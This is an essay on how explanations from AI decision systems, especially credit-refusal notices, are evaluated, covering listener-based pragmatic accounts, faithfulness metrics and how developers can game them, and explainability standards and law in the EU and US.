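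This account has an answer to Kitcher and Salmon. An explanation must cite a cause, which rules out arbitrary notions of relevance, and the listener's decision determines which cause is best to cite. In the carriage accident, all four people describe parts of one causal story for different audiences. If the physician had witnessed the crash and a court asked whether the driver was distracted, an answer about internal injuries would not help the court.

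The pragmatic listener also matters for refusal notices. In the credit model where either a missed payment or a court judgment is enough for a refusal, a notice that mentions only the missed payment is true. But an applicant who assumes the lender would have mentioned anything else that mattered will conclude that the judgment is harmless. Common faithfulness metrics don't measure what readers infer from omissions.

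### Who sets the context

Someone still has to specify the listener's beliefs, options and payoffs. Alice could ask Bob, but a lender that sends the same notice to thousands of people has to work with a mixture of listeners. Harding and colleagues allow for this by weighting each possible decision by how likely the listener is to face it.

Suppose that 80% of refused applicants want to reapply and 20% want to challenge the decision. One notice is worth 5 to those who reapply and nothing to those who challenge, so it scores 0.8 × 5 = 4. Another is worth 2 to those who reapply and 10 to those who challenge, so it scores 1.6 + 2 = 3.6. The first notice scores higher, even though it is worth nothing to a fifth of the applicants. Surveys and experiments could establish all these numbers, but they couldn't show that adding them up is a fair way to treat the minority.

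When the speaker has little idea what the listener will do, Harding and colleagues propose a default called the *manipulation game*. The listener picks one factor to change, and their score is the probability that changing it would change the outcome. Suppose 10% of houses have thatched roofs, there is a drought 80% of the time, and the two are independent. If a fire needs both, changing the roof makes a difference 80% of the time and changing the weather only 10%, so the speaker should mention the thatch. If either is enough to cause a fire, changing the roof makes a difference 20% of the time and changing the weather 90%, so the speaker should mention the drought.

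This matches experiments in which people preferred to cite unusual causes when an outcome needed several causes together, and usual causes when each was enough by itself. The default therefore has some support as a description of how people explain things. It is less suitable as a rule for refusal notices because it assumes that the listener can change any factor, so it could favour telling applicants about their age, which they cannot change.

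Evaluators must also judge whose purpose should count. Harding and colleagues use the listener's decision, while Nyrup and Robinson use the purposes of whoever is discussing the explanation, which may differ from what the audience wants. On Nyrup and Robinson's view, a regulator could ask whether applicants can spot discrimination, even if most of them only want a loan. Evidence can't settle which approach to use, but it can correct mistaken assumptions about what people need. For example, Nyrup and Robinson describe a team that built a tool for detecting sepsis. Its clinicians wanted to know what data the model used and how the team had validated it, but not what had caused a patient's sepsis, since the treatment would be the same.

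Some researchers think that context includes more than a list of beliefs and payoffs. In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) argue that timing, tone and the history of a conversation help make an explanation effective. In *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026) treat explaining as an interaction rather than a transfer of information. Both points make evaluation harder, because evaluators have to assess a whole conversation, but they don't make it impossible in principle.

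Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) go further and suggest that explanations may emerge from the situation in which people interpret the model, rather than reside in the model at all. Taken literally, this would leave little for tests of faithfulness to measure. That seems too strong, because there is a definite answer to whether the model would have accepted an applicant without the missed payment, and it doesn't depend on who is asking.

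A more practical gap is that Harding and colleagues assume the listener already knows which factors might matter, though they acknowledge that explanations are often most useful when they introduce one the listener had never considered.

### Feeling that one understands

Another objection is that people's own sense that they understand, the most obvious evidence of a successful explanation, is unreliable. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, and that it comes partly from overconfidence and hindsight. Trout supposes, for example, that the ancient physician Galen was very satisfied with his diagnosis of melancholy as an excess of black bile. The feeling can also do harm, because people who have it tend to stop looking for an explanation. Training doesn't seem to remove the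 problem, since *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that scientists also overestimate how deeply they understand things.

If Trout is right, satisfaction ratings are a poor measure of understanding. The Social Security experiment also suggests this, since people were about as satisfied with an agent that gave empty explanations as with one that gave helpful ones. Formulas for plausibility have a related weakness, because Galen's diagnosis would have matched the expectations of anyone who shared his theory.

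The usual reply is to test what people can do. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, sort the relevant abilities into six groups: recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. The abilities needed vary from person to person. If an AI system ranks job applicants, a rejected applicant may want to be able to explain a single result, while a developer needs to be able to redesign the system. Simulatability mostly covers predicting, so a standard that used it alone would leave the other abilities largely untested.

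Trout could accept this reply, because he objects to relying on the feeling of understanding, not to the idea of it. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* counts him among those who identify understanding by what people can do. People's ratings of their own understanding may still be useful alongside tests of ability. Speith and colleagues cite work by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who compared how well people thought they understood everyday objects with how well they could explain them in diagrams, and found that people were systematically overconfident. An evaluator could make the same comparison for AI explanations and treat high ratings with poor test results as a warning.

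Tests of ability miss some things too. Someone who has memorised that a model refuses people with missed payments may predict most of its outputs without knowing when the rule stops applying. A broader test would expose this, but only if the tester thought to include such cases. Speith and colleagues say they are not defining understanding, and they accept that theories about people's mental representations may capture something important that theirs does not.

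Some abilities also have no agreed right answers to score against. Evaluators can check a prediction about a model's output against the output itself, but they have no comparable way to check whether a refusal was justified. Two people could both follow the model's reasoning perfectly and still disagree about whether it is acceptable to use someone's postcode.

Some people want to understand an explanation even if they won't act on it. The parents of a patient in a coma, for example, may have no decision left to make but still want to make sense of what happened. A test could check whether they can retell the explanation accurately, but not whether it helped them make sense of what happened.

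### Reasons that lenders and doctors owe people

Nyrup and Robinson consider a case in which a model predicts that a patient will not recover, and relatives who believe in astrology ask why. If the only purpose were to help the relatives tell a coherent story, an explanation based on the stars would count as good on Nyrup and Robinson's definition. Nyrup and Robinson reply that this is rarely the only purpose, and that a duty to give patients truthful information about their condition and the basis of decisions about them is widely accepted in medical ethics. They allow that comfort might matter more for some terminally ill patients, but they would rather people argue about that openly than settle it through a definition of "explanation".

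Harding and colleagues' formula has a similar gap. It scores the payoff and has no separate term for truth, so it could give a high score to a falsehood that led someone to a better decision.

Still, much of what people are entitled to know fits a decision framework. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank that tells an applicant she would have got the loan with a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller request. The bank deliberately doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she were a man. She couldn't use that fact to reapply, but she could use it to challenge the decision, so an evaluator can account for it by adding "challenge" to the framework's list of possible actions.

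Suppose that 10% of refusals are unjustified, that a challenge costs the applicant 1, and that a successful one brings them 5. Without reasons, a challenge has an average payoff of 0.1 × 5 − 1 = −0.5, so a self-interested applicant wouldn't make one. If true reasons reveal which refusals are unjustified, the affected applicants challenge them and gain 4 each, an average of 0.4 across everyone refused. The applicant with the bankruptcy still gains nothing. But if nobody can tell in advance who would benefit, the average gain is an argument for giving everyone their reasons.

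The argument disappears if an auditor finds and corrects every unjustified refusal without involving the applicants. Reasons would then improve no decision, yet many people would say that the lender still owes them. An evaluator could build this into the utility function:

u′ = u(a, s) + λ × (1 if the person receives a true reason, 0 if not).

The framework would now favour giving reasons, but only because the evaluator added λ to the formula. It would assign a value of λ even to an explanation that tells an ideal reasoner nothing new. The formula assumes that people are entitled to reasons, but it can't justify that judgement.

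Writing the judgement down still has some benefits. Suppose a lender rejects an unexplainable model whose decisions are worth 0.05 more per applicant, solely so that it can give reasons. The lender is acting as if λ, the value of being able to give reasons, were at least 0.05, and others can ask whether it applies the same figure elsewhere.

Such a bonus also implies that a large enough gain could make up for withholding the truth. Someone who thinks of reasons as a right would reject that trade and require every system to give true reasons before any payoffs are compared. That requirement is just as easy to write as a formula, and the mathematics gives no grounds for choosing between the two versions. Both need a test of faithfulness to establish whether a reason is true.

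### When developers optimise for the score

The wrapper that Hsia and colleagues built raised comprehensiveness without improving any explanation. On a set of yes-or-no questions, it raised the combined comprehensiveness and sufficiency of LIME's rationales from 0.16 to 1.00, the highest total possible. They also examined EVAL-X, a set of metrics that other researchers had designed to catch rationales that secretly encode the answer. EVAL-X measures how well a separate model, trained on texts with random words missing, can recover the right label from the rationale alone. Hsia and colleagues found two simple ways to encode the answer that still got the best possible EVAL-X scores.

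Replacing formulas with human judgement would not prevent gaming. A developer who needs high trust ratings can write explanations that people find reassuring. Gilpin and colleagues warn that a system can become trusted without being trustworthy, and compare this to "dark patterns", interface designs that trick users into acting against their own goals. The bank in the example from Martens and colleagues doesn't need to lie, and its statement about income, job tenure and loan size could pass a test of faithfulness, because the problem is what the bank chose to leave out.

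The risk of gaming seems to be a stronger argument against fixed proxies, whether formulas or questionnaires, than against formal definitions. Hsia and colleagues say that the search for better metrics could still succeed despite their results. They point to differential privacy, a definition that researchers reached after years of other proposals. It limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person, whatever method an attacker tries.

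A lender's guarantee that it would accept any income above £45,000 is hard to game, because the lender can't prove it unless it is true. The lender could still guarantee something true but useless, such as acceptance at any income above £10 million, so a standard would have to specify which guarantees are useful.

Where no guarantee is available, evaluators can keep some tests secret, change them from time to time, and revalidate their metrics. However, scores from before and after a change are no longer comparable, and comparability is one of the main reasons for having shared formulas.

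### Which limits research could remove

These objections point to three different kinds of limit, and better mathematics would remove only some of them.

| Kind of limit | Examples | What would address it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of current metrics | Developers can inflate scores; models of the listener can't handle a factor that is new to them | Better metrics, broader tests of ability, guarantees |
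| Limits of any metric that ignores context | The main road and the car park get the same score; readers draw false conclusions from what a notice leaves out | Adding the listener's knowledge, question and options, based on evidence about real listeners |
| Choices of value | Whether a majority's needs can outweigh a minority's; whether true reasons are a bonus or a right; whether comfort can ever matter more than truth | A decision by someone who has to answer for it |

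Some disputes that appear to be about values are partly about facts. People who disagree about whether lenders should give reasons to every applicant they refuse may also disagree about how many unjustified refusals would otherwise go unnoticed. A lender could find out by giving reasons to a random half of refused applicants and comparing how many successful challenges each half makes. If the numbers were the same, supporters of giving reasons would have to argue that the lender owes them to its applicants.

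## Writing explanation quality into standards and law

Standards bodies and lawmakers have to make some of these choices for everyone. So far, they have agreed more on wording than on formulas. The two legal duties that matter most to a refused loan applicant, one in the EU and one in the US, are also written in ordinary language, so lenders have to work out the mathematics.

### What the standards bodies have fixed

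The main international document is TS 6254, a technical specification that ISO/IEC (2025) published in September. National standards bodies agree on common standards through ISO and IEC. The introduction notes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field, and the document uses "explainability" as the umbrella term, meaning that a given audience can understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. It describes explanation methods and the people who might need them, and includes a short clause on evaluation. Its stated scope is limited to description and guidance and does not mention minimum scores for explanations.

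A draft that ISO/IEC circulated in March 2025 separates a *rationale*, information that affected the system's decision, from a *justification*, information that is enough to support the decision but may not have affected it. In an earlier example, a program read a court judgment only if the applicant had no missed payment. For an applicant with both, the missed payment is a rationale and the judgment is only a justification. The draft allows an explanation to express either one, so a notice that gave the judgment as the reason would count as an explanation even though the program never read the judgment.

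The draft also uses some words differently from most researchers. Its rationales need not be parts of the input, and its "simulatability" is a person's ability to apply the system's criteria in their head. Its "behavioural accuracy" is how well the outcomes suggested by an explanation match the system's actual decisions. This is close to faithfulness, but the draft defines it without a formula.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a broader approach. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) ask that a system give reasons, the intended recipients understand them, the reasons correctly reflect how the system works, and the system operate only where it is reliable. They deliberately leave room for different accuracy metrics, because a short explanation may suit one audience but omit details that another needs.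 The report is meant as a roadmap for later measurement, and nobody has to comply with it.

In Germany, DIN SPEC 92001-3 (DIN, 2023) lists qualities such as "fidelity and accuracy", "stability and consistency" and "psychological appropriateness". Dembinsky and colleagues treat stability (which they call continuity) and consistency as separate properties, so the two sets of categories don't quite match. DIN describes the document as a guide and states that it is not a requirements specification.

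IEEE 2894, an active guide from the engineering association IEEE (2024), covers definitions, types of method and performance evaluation. A more ambitious project, P2976, would produce the *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which would set out the requirements a system must meet to be recognised as partially or strongly explainable. Of these documents, it comes closest to a shared pass mark. IEEE authorised the project in its current form only in November 2025, so there is no finished standard to apply. A label for the whole system would also be open to Nyrup and Robinson's objection that a model can be explainable to neuroscientists but not to a patient's family.

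| Document | Status in late 2026 | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Published in September 2025 | Shared terms, with guidance on methods and evaluation |
| NIST IR 8312 | Report from September 2021 | Shared terms, in the form of four principles |
| DIN SPEC 92001-3 | Published in August 2023 and current | Shared terms, with no requirements |
| IEEE 2894-2024 | Active guide | Shared terms, with guidance on evaluation |
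| IEEE P2976 | Project in progress | Would set requirements for calling a system explainable |
| prEN 18229-2 | European draft on transparency | Would set terms and requirements for transparency |

The European work could matter most, because a company that follows a *harmonised* standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the EU's AI Act. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the European Commission announced the first such standard on 19 October 2026. It covers quality management, so a lender would not use it to test its refusal notices. The transparency part of CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* is more relevant, since its scope includes requirements as well as terminology, but it is still a draft, as the prefix "prEN" indicates. The draft on human oversight, which appeared in Germany as DIN's *AI trustworthiness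 framework* (2026), was open for public comment until 7 October 2026.

### What a refused applicant can ask for in the EU

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on what a person must be able to understand about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found them insufficiently creditworthy. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

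The court held that the customer could ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit assessor had actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, so that the person can challenge the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If a company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

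In effect, the ruling requires explanations to be both faithful and understandable, without giving a formula for either. The model's full code would be faithful but would fail because applicants couldn't understand it. The court's suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation, which a company can check by running the model again with the changed data. But in the credit model where either a missed payment or a court judgment is enough for a refusal, clearing only one doesn't change the outcome, so an applicant told only that might conclude that neither mattered.

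The AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including most that score individuals' creditworthiness. Article 13, quoted by Haufe and colleagues, requires developers to design these systems "to enable deployers to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a lender. Article 86 gives the people affected a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it probably matters most when a loan officer makes the final decision with the system's help.

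Neither article has a metric, and lenders have some time before the first applies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 and that it will take full effect in 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

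Article 13 is one of the postponed duties, but it is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. A lender would be unwise to assume it can ignore requests for explanations until December 2027, especially as the GDPR right already applies.

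### The US duty to state principal reasons

Under 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses credit must send a notice with the "principal reasons". According to Shanklin and colleagues, this requirement was meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications.

The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the duty, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system can cite only factors the system scored and can't leave out a principal reason. In 2025, the regulator withdrew guidance that had explicitly applied the duty to complex algorithms. A 2026 rule removed a test for discriminatory effects from Regulation B. Neither change affected the duty to give accurate reasons.

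Under this wording, the explanation should be faithful to the model rather than to the data. Suppose a model uses an applicant's region only as a suppressor, to correct a noisy income figure. Region could still be a principal reason because the model scored it, even if region has no association with default.

The wording also seems to require more than some metrics can check. If a program never read an applicant's court judgment, the judgment was not a factor "actually considered", even if it would have been enough for a refusal. In the terms of the ISO/IEC draft, the lender must give the applicant a rationale, not just a justification. A faithfulness metric based only on outputs can't tell a rationale from a justification.

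The law does not fix the number of reasons a lender must give, although more than four are unlikely to help, according to the official interpretation. Lenders don't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and they can choose their own method for selecting reasons. Under the official interpretation, for example, they can name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or for all applicants.

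### How one bank would choose the reasons

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for more complex models in 2022, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Shanklin and colleagues used it to test whether a real setting can justify the choices in a faithfulness metric. The procedure has four steps:

1. Group related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as several measures of credit history.
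2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors, using Shapley values with the reference as the baseline.
4. Name the *k* factors with the largest shares.

The score is the log-odds of default, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the estimated probability of default. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of a fixed length, this procedure always selects the notice that does best on a version of faithfulness correlation:

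faithfulness of notice N = Corr[ s(x) − s(x with the factors in D at reference values), share of N's factors that are in D ].

Here D is a randomly chosen group of factors, and the probability of choosing each group depends on its size. With four factors, each single factor and each group of three is twice as likely as each pair. The result shows which definition of faithfulness the bank implicitly uses. The bank also couldn't cite a high score on this metric as independent evidence for its notices, because the procedure guarantees that the notices get the highest score available.

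#### Choosing the reference profile

The reference can determine which reason comes first. Suppose the log-odds of default rise by 0.04 for each percentage point of available credit an applicant uses, and fall by 0.2 for each year of credit history. An applicant uses 60% of their available credit and has a four-year history.

| Reference profile | Share for credit use | Share for short history | First reason |
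|---|---|---|---|
| Strong applicant: 10% use, 20 years | 2.0 | 3.2 | Short history |
| Just approved: 30% use, 6 years | 1.2 | 0.4 | Credit use |
| Just approved: 50% use, 10 years | 0.4 | 1.2 | Short history |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the notice justifies a reference near the approval cut-off. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. Applicants need to know where they fell short of qualifying, not how they compare with an ideal customer. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each input.

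This argument seems right but incomplete. The last two profiles in the table have the same score, so they are equally close to the cut-off, yet their first reasons differ. The law is also more permissive than the argument suggests. Shanklin and colleagues cite the official example that uses people who only just passed, but the other official example uses all applicants.

#### Dividing a joint effect

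The setting gives less guidance on how to treat factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the log-odds only when both are present. Late payments and recent credit inquiries act independently, adding 3 and 2.5 respectively.

| Factor | Share under the bank's procedure | Fall in log-odds if only this is corrected |
|---|---|---|
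| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But if approval requires a fall of 3.5, correcting credit use alone would be enough, while correcting either of the listed factors alone would not. If the credit-use figure were a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

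Ranking factors by the right-hand column would fix this case but fail in others. For the applicant with both a missed payment and a court judgment, correcting either one alone has no effect, so both would get zero. The bank's procedure handles that case better because it splits the joint effect between them and names both. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender needs a further argument for how it divides joint effects. They leave the rest of the metric, including the use of a correlation, for future work.

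| Choice | What the law or the notice supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Model or data | Factors that the model scored | Nothing, for this purpose |
| Grouping of inputs | Factors that an applicant can recognise | Where to draw the lines between factors |
| Reference profile | One tied to the standard for approval | Which of many such profiles |
| Joint effects | Competing arguments | Whether to divide them or rank by what correction would achieve |
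| Number of reasons | A short list | The exact number |

How a bank groups factors deserves more attention. Six measures of credit history may rank first if the bank combines them into one factor, but all six may be left off the notice if it lists them separately.

### A record for any domain

An evaluator should at least report the choices that the law and the form of the notice leave open. Gipiškis and Kurasova's card documents a metric, but a reader judging a particular explanation also needs to know how someone used the metric and for whom. The table shows an eight-entry record, filled in for the made-up credit model and an applicant with a missed payment, a court judgment, a short credit history and a recent change of address.

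| Entry | Refusal notice naming the missed payment and the court judgment |
|---|---|
| What is explained | One automated refusal by one version of the model, with an estimated default risk of 0.90 and a cut-off of 0.50 |
| Audience | The applicant, with no knowledge of statistics |
| Purpose | To help the applicant find errors and see what would have to change |
| Properties | Faithfulness to the model; compactness; the reader's understanding of how the two facts combine |
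| Exact metric and parameters | Comprehensiveness, setting both facts to "no" together: 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. The metric suits the purpose because it shows what correcting both would achieve. Correcting either alone: 0 |
| Checks passed | Highest comprehensiveness of all six possible pairs of facts; correcting both facts reverses the decision |
| Human evidence | None. Nobody has tested whether applicants realise that they must clear both entries |
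| Known failures | The notice doesn't say that either fact is enough for a refusal; the metric favours longer lists and can't show whether the model read both facts |

The record makes this notice's weakness easy to see. The score of 0.60 is good evidence that the two facts mattered together, but an applicant could still spend months clearing only one of them without benefit. The lender could fix this by adding a sentence to the notice and then testing it with readers. The metric entry also includes a reason for choosing that metric, since Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting a metric's specification with its justification.

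The same entries would work in other settings with different contents. Gilpin and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car interpreted its sensors, the passenger wants to know that it hit the wall to save a life, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage. This event would need three records because each explanation has a different audience and purpose. For a language model's written reasoning, the metric entry would have to specify the hint and the judge, since Young found that the choice of judge can change the score.

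### A reporting format or a pass mark

A lender could honestly complete every entry in a fixed format and keep sending misleading notices. Writing "none" under human evidence would satisfy the format. The lender could also try several metrics and report the most favourable one, unless it had to choose the metric before seeing the results. A pass mark is easier to enforce than a fixed format and gives the lender a reason to improve.

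But numerical pass marks are unreliable even in simple cases. Suppose a standard required a comprehensiveness of at least 0.5. The notice above would pass. But if another model gave an applicant a risk of 0.55 and never gave anyone less than 0.20, the largest possible fall would be 0.35, so even a perfect explanation of that refusal would fail. An evaluator could instead divide the fall by the largest possible fall. The notice would then score 0.60/0.66, or 91%, but a notice listing all four facts would score 100%. That longer notice would stay within the four reasons that the official interpretation advises, but it would suggest to the applicant that a change of address was a principal reason for the refusal.

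A standard can set some pass marks without a numerical threshold. It could require that the model scored every factor in the notice, that the reference profile is one the lender would approve, and that any change the notice presents as sufficient reverses the decision when someone reruns the model. US law already includes the first requirement. Such rules apply equally well to models with very different scores, but they set only a minimum.

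A numerical pass mark makes most sense when it applies to a single use and there is evidence about the readers. For example, a credit regulator could require that 80% of test readers understand that they must clear both entries. Evidence could show how many people misunderstand each version of a notice, but someone would still have to decide that it is acceptable for one reader in five to misunderstand. Daly, Stumpf and Teso list developing consistent metrics and fitting them to specific uses as separate challenges. A regulator responsible for one sector is better placed to do both than a committee writing a standard for every sector.

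It therefore seems best to require the record everywhere, add yes-or-no rules where the purpose is clear, and leave numerical thresholds to regulators who can defend them for a particular use. The record would take up lenders' time, and a regulator could test whether it leads to better notices before making it compulsory.

Whoever sets a threshold also has to explain it. If a harmonised European standard included one, the organisations that draft these standards would in practice decide how much misunderstanding the law allows. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission in November 2026 to make the development of these standards more transparent.
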